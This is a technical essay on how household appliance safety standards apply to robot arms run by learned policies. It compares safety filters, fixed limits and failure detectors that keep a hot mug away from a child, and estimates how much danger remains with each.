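Some specialists conclude that learned components should stay out of safety functions where possible. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers decide before development begins whether to use machine learning, and that they must program any safety requirement they can completely specify. Morikawa and Matsubara say that current functional safety standards do not allow safety requirements with built-in failure probabilities, and that learned components cannot meet those standards directly. In one of their approaches, a separate monitor takes over the safety function, so the learned component no longer has to meet that function's requirements.

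The opposing argument is that requirements, reviews and tests exist to find mistakes before a product reaches a home, and that data requirements and planned trials can serve the same purpose. The new documents for cars and aircraft are based on this idea, as is the unfinished TS 22440.

Annex H requires measures against systematic faults but also accepts "other methods" that incorporate "disciplined and structured processes including design and test phases". A manufacturer could argue that controlled data collection, recorded training, planned trials and versioned weights fit this description. VDE did not have to decide such a case, because NXP's routines followed the standard measures.

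Annex H permits other channel structures only if they provide an equivalent level of safety, but the allowance for other development methods, as VDE's report describes it, has no such condition. A manufacturer could therefore follow a disciplined process and still produce a policy that is too dangerous. VDE's list for Annex R, which covers the whole appliance, contains no allowance for other development methods, so an argument that succeeds for the control under IEC 60730-1 may fail for the robot under IEC 60335-1.

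A disciplined training process is possible and worth requiring because it would catch omissions such as demonstrations at an empty table. But it is a weak basis for making the policy the only protection against a scald, since the tests a manufacturer can afford support a limit near 1 in 1,000, and protection against scalds needs a much stricter limit.

Salay and Czarnecki's rule that developers should program whatever they can specify avoids part of this difficulty. They consider it impossible to completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", but possible to specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which also covers pedestrians. In the kitchen, the manufacturer could likewise replace "never carry hot liquid over a person" with a stricter rule against carrying it over anything that stands higher than the table. The program enforcing this rule would not have to recognise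 people, although the robot would sometimes take a longer path to avoid an object such as a cereal box.

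## Limits and monitors that define danger independently of the policy

The plausibility check comes closest of the measures in the Class B fault table to testing whether an appliance is behaving safely. The table accepts it for faults in a controller's inputs and outputs. Some versions are very narrow, such as the analog test in NXP's *IEC 60730 Class B Software for LPC553x MCUs*, which measures three known voltages and checks that each result is within about 10% of the expected value. This test can detect a broken converter but not whether the water is too hot.

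AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level*, a guide from a car-industry software standards partnership, describes plausibility checks that can also compare several values, such as a car's speed with its engine speed and gear. The guide is mainly about random faults, but it notes that systematic faults can cause the same kinds of error, so the same checks may detect them.

Suppose a washing machine's main program mistakenly has a limit of 99 °C instead of 90 °C, and a separate routine turns the heater off at 93 °C whatever the main program commands. The routine catches the mistake, even though the hardware works and the main program runs exactly as written, because its 93 °C limit was chosen independently of the main program's limit.

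This routine depends on a criterion for danger (93 °C), a sensor that can detect it, enough time to act and a safe state to enter. All four are easy to provide in a washing machine, because water heats slowly and turning the heater off is safe. AUTOSAR warns that the quality of a plausibility check depends on how well the designer can define the limits, and that the check generally cannot return the system to a good state. The designers of a robot arm therefore have to work out both the criterion and the safe state.

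For the mug, the criterion could be a minimum horizontal distance between an open container of hot liquid and any person. How large the distance must be depends on how fast the monitor reacts. Suppose the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second, the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.1 seconds to stop. Meanwhile, a child leans toward the mug at 1 metre per second:

1 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 / 2 ≈ 0.36 metres

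The monitor has to intervene while the mug is still at least 36 centimetres away, plus a margin for measurement errors. If it needed 0.5 seconds to react, the distance would be 74 centimetres, and at many kitchen tables the arm would have no permitted path left.

### Fixed limits

The simplest monitors enforce a fixed limit on one quantity. They need few sensors and little code, and testers can check them by exceeding the limit. The table shows how four such limits apply to the mug example.

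| Limit on | Effect on the path over the child | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Arm speed | None, because the arm moves slowly | Slower deliveries |
| Contact force | None until the arm touches someone | Small for light objects |
| Temperature of anything the robot lifts | Prevents it | No hot drinks |
| Reach | Prevents it if the child is outside the permitted area | No deliveries outside that area |

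Limits on speed and force reduce injuries from being hit or squeezed, but the danger in the mug example comes from hot water above a person. A speed limit still helps other monitors, because a slower arm travels less distance before it stops.

The limits on temperature and reach can prevent the dangerous path without the need to recognise a child, but only by forbidding much of what the robot is for. A manufacturer could accept this for some products, such as an arm that serves only cold drinks. To allow hot drinks at an occupied table, the monitor needs information about where people are.

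### Safety filters that override the policy

A safety filter is a program between the policy and the motors that changes a command when it would bring the robot too close to a hazard. Many filters use a control barrier function, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as a fast and minimally invasive way of enforcing safety. The function h measures the remaining margin, such as the distance from the mug to the edge of a keep-out zone. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem for each command:

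minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

u_policy is the policy's command and u is the command the arm carries out. The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the policy's. The condition limits the rate at which the margin may shrink to α times its size. With α = 10 per second, the margin may shrink at up to 1 metre per second when it is 10 centimetres, at up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 1 centimetre, and not at all when it is zero. An arm approaching at 0.25 metres per second would begin to slow only 2.5 centimetres from the zone, so the zone has to include the distance needed for reaction and braking.

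In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested a filter with this value of α. At the start of each task, a vision-language model names an object for the robot to avoid, a detector finds it in the camera images, and a depth measurement gives its position and size. The filter represents the object as an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five more. It adjusts the policy's commands, nominally 20 times a second, to keep the arm's ellipsoids away from the object's. A simple tracking method updates the object's position on every fifth step.

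In simulation, the unfiltered policy disturbed the object in 65.6% of attempts, averaged over six conditions in which the object stayed still or moved in different ways. With the filter, this fell to 27.3%, and the share of attempts that completed the task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. On a real arm, contact with the object fell from 11 of 16 attempts to 3 of 16, a difference that chance would produce about 1% of the time.

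The filter therefore prevented many collisions without changing the policy's weights, but it was far from reliable. It did not protect the elbow or upper arm. The tracking assumed that the object stayed at the same height and did not turn much, and the filter did not account for movement between updates. The mathematics guarantees safety only under conditions that the real system did not meet, including a fixed hazard and exact measurements, so Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result.

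When no command satisfied all the constraints, the program carried out the policy's original command. That may be acceptable in a research prototype. But if a protective function in an appliance can't find a safe command, it has to put the arm into a safe state, because the policy's command is already known to break a constraint.

To protect the child from the mug, the filter would also need a differently shaped zone. An ellipsoid around the child prevents a collision but lets the mug pass 30 centimetres above the child's head. Because water falls, the zone has to extend upward from the child in a column, and the mug has to count as part of the arm. Agarwal's system also chooses its hazard once, at the start of the task, so it would have no zone for a child who sat down afterwards.

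With those changes, a keep-out zone catches the path over the child if the monitor detects the child. A depth sensor above the table is enough if the rule covers anything higher than the tabletop. A monitor that has to recognise people probably needs a trained network. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a trained network that recognises pedestrians for an emergency braking system. The system ran only in a simulator under very restricted driving conditions, yet the safety case required 34 separate pieces of evidence.

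Some filters get their information from the policy itself. The one in *Your Model Already Knows* uses the policy's attention, the internal values that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the result. This reduces computation, but if the policy gives little weight to the child, the filter may too.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Developers train or tune a learned detector on examples instead of writing it a rule about hot water. They hope it will raise an alarm when the policy is likely to go wrong. One type flags inputs unlike the training data, such as a person at the table when every demonstration took place at an empty table.

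*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) tested three such detectors on four image classifiers. Unfamiliar pictures were added to the ordinary test pictures, and each detector was set to reject 95% of the unfamiliar ones. When the unfamiliar pictures came from a varied collection of everyday images, the detectors also rejected 46% to 72% of the ordinary pictures. A kitchen robot with a detector like this would stop too often to be useful.

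With one classifier, all three detectors failed even on pure random noise. To reject 95% of the noise, they had to reject at least 97% of the ordinary pictures, because the classifier was more confident about the noise than about most real pictures. All three detectors rely on the classifier's own output scores, so they can fail when the classifier is confidently wrong. These are older results on small pictures, and newer detectors may do better, but the results still clearly show that a monitor can fail on the same inputs as the network it monitors.

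### Detectors of impending task failure

Another type of detector learns from a robot's successful and failed attempts. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two networks. The first estimates from the current camera images how likely the attempt is to fail. The second uses the policy's next commands to predict the first network's representation of the scene after the robot has carried them out, and estimates the risk of failure at that point. The detector raises an alarm if either estimate exceeds a threshold set using successful attempts.

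The separate rates in the table are calculated from the three combined scores published for each of four policies tested in simulation. The last column shows how much of an attempt had passed, on average, when the monitor raised its first alarm, counting only the failures it detected.

| Policy and task set | Failures detected | False alarms in successful attempts | Time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
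| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 81% | 27% | 17% |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 78% | 5% | 22% |
| π₀.₅, RoboTwin | 86% | 29% | 20% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 66% | 11% | 39% |

The alarms come early enough to be useful in many tasks, but the monitor misses between one in seven and one in three failures. The warning times also look better than they are. Where 27% of successful attempts set off an alarm, some early alarms in failed attempts were probably false too, and the attempts happened to fail later.

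Diff-DAgger, an earlier method used for comparison, gave the earliest warnings for π₀. By the same arithmetic, it detected 99% of the failures but also raised an alarm in about 93% of the successful attempts, so its early warnings were of little use.

Liu and colleagues also tested their monitor on a real robot. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Guessing gives 50%. The monitor scored 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. It added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy needed. The researchers recorded the alarms but let the robot carry on, so the results do not show how often an alarm would have stopped the arm in time.

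For the mug, the main problem is how failure is defined. The researchers labelled each attempt by whether the robot completed the task, and trained the monitor to assign zero risk to every moment of a successful attempt. A monitor trained on successful deliveries that passed over a child would learn that this path is normal.

The manufacturer could instead use a safety rule to label attempts and a mannequin to record many dangerous ones. The monitor would then have a suitable criterion, but if its detection rate stayed within the table's range, it would still miss 14% to 34% of the dangerous paths.

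A monitor that cannot read the policy's internal signals has one fewer way of repeating the policy's mistakes. *RAFAIL* (2026) describes such a detector, which tracks the relationships between objects that matter for the task, such as a gripper and a cup, and learns from successful demonstrations how important each relationship is. If nobody sat at the table in those demonstrations, however, the detector would have no data showing that the distance between the cup and a person is important. It would then have the same gap in its data as the policy, even though the two are separate.

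Learned methods are most useful for hazards that engineers can observe but find hard to describe in a formula. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, a 2025 paper on learned safety filters, used the example of a robot spilling the contents of a bag. Without a filter, the robot always lifted the bag and spilled it. A simple filter that replaced the original commands near danger prevented most of the lifting but left the robot little freedom to move.

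### How much danger remains

A monitor reduces danger in proportion to the share of dangerous commands that it catches in time:

remaining danger = policy danger rate × (1 − share caught)

In the household that asks for two hot drinks a day, the policy carries about 1.1 drinks a year over someone. Two of the table's figures come from Agarwal's tests, where the filter removed 58% of the collisions in simulation and 73% on the real arm. Those were collisions with objects, so these percentages only illustrate the scale.

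| Share caught | Drinks carried over someone per year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 11 months |
| 58% | 0.46 | 2 years |
| 73% | 0.30 | 3 years |
| 99% | 0.011 | 90 years |
| 99.9% | 0.0011 | 900 years |

The share of people a monitor detects has to be measured in situations where the policy goes wrong. Suppose a monitor detects 99.5% of people in ordinary kitchens but only 70% where the policy fails, perhaps because poor light affects both. The correct figure is 70%, which leaves about 0.33 dangerous deliveries a year. A manufacturer who used 99.5% would expect 0.005 and underestimate the rate by a factor of 60.

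The relation also gives the minimum detection rate for the monitor. At SIL 2, the robot in this household may make at most 12 dangerous deliveries per million requests. The policy alone produces 1,500, so the monitor has to catch at least 99.2% of them.

Demonstrating this takes far fewer trials than the roughly 250,000 that the policy alone would need. Testers can deliberately steer the arm toward a mannequin, so every trial is dangerous. About 375 varied trials without a miss then support a figure of 99.2% with 95% confidence. The manufacturer would also need a few thousand more trials to establish the policy's own error rate.

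### The policy as Class A and the monitor as Class B

These figures suggest a design in which the policy does the task and a small, separate monitor prevents harm. The manufacturer treats the policy as Class A software, which nobody relies on for safety, and the monitor as Class B. Intertek says developers should consider Annex H of IEC 60730-1 whenever a design includes protective or limiting controls, or firmware involved in safety decisions, and the monitor is both.

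The design works only if the policy cannot interfere with the monitor. In October 2025, IEC added three terms to IEC 60335-1 that help describe this requirement. Safety-related software implements safety functions. Partitioning is a technique for splitting software into modules with different functions and defined interfaces. Software separation keeps functions apart, so that they interact only through defined data interfaces. According to IEC's list of contents, Annex R of the amended edition has a table of partitioning principles and a figure with examples of separation.

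Separation can be physical or virtual. IEC's example of physical separation is the use of separate microprocessors on independent hardware. Its example of virtual separation is one microprocessor with properly separated routines, dedicated memory, and checks on timing and errors. When safety modules share a chip with other modules, partitioning helps prevent one from accidentally running the other's code or overwriting its memory.

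Two processors are the more natural choice for a robot, because the policy needs a powerful chip and the monitor does not. In Agarwal's system, the filter's calculation took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while one run of the policy took about 177 milliseconds even after the researchers simplified it. The two ran on different parts of the same laptop processor. A manufacturer whose product shared one processor this way would have to show that the policy's computation could not delay the monitor.

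With this design, the tests and rules from the appliance standards protect the part that matters for safety. Suppose the monitor stores the radius of the keep-out zone as 36 centimetres (00100100 in eight bits), and the bit worth 32 flips. The radius becomes 4 centimetres, and the mug can pass beside the child. A checksum detects the change. The rules for avoiding systematic faults also work again, because a reviewer can trace "keep hot liquid 36 centimetres from people" to a few lines of code and compare the number with the stopping calculation.

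Self-tests matter more for a monitor than for the policy's computer, because a monitor can fail without anyone noticing. If the monitor's hardware fails dangerously 1,000 times per billion hours and nobody tests it, a robot that is switched on for ten years will be unprotected for about 4% of that time on average. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous commands when it works would then catch only about 95% overall, so about five times as many would get through. If self-tests detect 99% of these failures and stop the arm at once, the unprotected time falls to about 0.04%.

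The earlier figure of 99.2% depends on the policy avoiding people most of the time. Treating the policy as Class A rules out this reliance, so the manufacturer has to assume that the arm would carry the mug over someone whenever a person sits in the way. If someone is in the way in 5% of requests, the monitor has to catch 99.976% of the dangerous paths, and supporting that figure takes about 12,500 staged trials.

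At two minutes each, these trials would occupy one robot for about 17 days, which is still practical. The manufacturer can then retrain the policy every month without repeating them, because the result doesn't depend on how safely the policy behaves. The monitor must enforce the speed limit used in the stopping calculation, however, or a new policy might move the arm too fast for the monitor to stop it in time.

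The monitor's class depends on whether an assessor treats the policy's mistakes as faults. Under IEC's 2007 test, Class B software causes a hazard only if it fails in the presence of another fault. A broken monitor causes no hazard until the policy makes a dangerous mistake, so the monitor fits Class B if that mistake counts as the other fault. But the older definition that Microchip reproduces excludes software faults, so the policy's mistake would not count under it because the policy is software.

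Class B also allows for only a single fault, which is reasonable when faults are rare. A washing machine's thermostat may fail once in its lifetime, but this policy makes a dangerous mistake about once a year in every home, so a dangerous delivery would soon follow if the monitor broke. Class C would be the more cautious choice for this policy's monitor, though Class B is easier to defend if a policy rarely makes such mistakes.

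### Appliances designed on new principles

According to the introduction to IEC 60335-1, an appliance that complies with the text does not necessarily comply with the standard's safety principles if it has other features that impair safety. A test house could therefore object to the path over the child even if the robot passed every test in Annex R. A manufacturer might argue that a robot without a monitor complies because no clause prohibits moving hot water over people, but the introduction makes this argument weak.

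The introduction also advises countries that extend the standard to "appliances designed on new principles" to define the appliance's normal operation and specify whether it works attended or unattended. If the arm's normal operation includes serving hot drinks while people sit at the table, the manufacturer has to deal with the path over the child as part of ordinary use. Otherwise, the instructions have to tell people to leave the table, which many won't do.

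The standard's scope leaves room for dispute about children. It covers reasonably foreseeable hazards to everyone, but generally does not take into account children playing with the appliance. A child sitting at the table is not playing with the robot, but one who pulls on its arm as it goes past may be, even though a manufacturer could easily foresee this.

### When no simple criterion or safe stop exists

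A keep-out zone suits the mug because the robot never needs to hold the water above a child. Other tasks require the robot to touch or approach the person who could get hurt. Agarwal limits the filter to objects that the robot has no reason to touch, and says that tasks involving contact with the hazard need other constraints. A robot that helps someone dress cannot stay 36 centimetres away from them. Its monitor could limit force, but a gentle pull in the wrong direction can still injure a stiff shoulder.

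Some hazards have no useful measure of distance. A robot that tidies a bathroom might pour an acidic cleaner into a bucket that already contains bleach, which releases toxic gas. Every movement would be slow, gentle and far from people. To catch this, a monitor would need data on what is in both containers. A list of forbidden combinations covers only those someone thought to include. The manufacturer may have to forbid the whole activity, for example by preventing the robot from picking up cleaning products.

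The monitor also depends on having a safe state, and stopping a robot is not always safe. An arm that stops too sharply can spill the water, and one that loses power may drop the mug. If the monitor cuts the motors while a robot is helping a frail person out of a chair, the person may fall.

The manufacturer can avoid some of these cases by having the monitor act earlier. If the monitor stops the mug at the edge of the keep-out zone, and the braking is gentle enough, the arm can wait there with the mug level. But a child can move under an arm that has already stopped. The monitor then needs another safe response, such as moving the mug back the way it came after checking that nobody has moved into that path.
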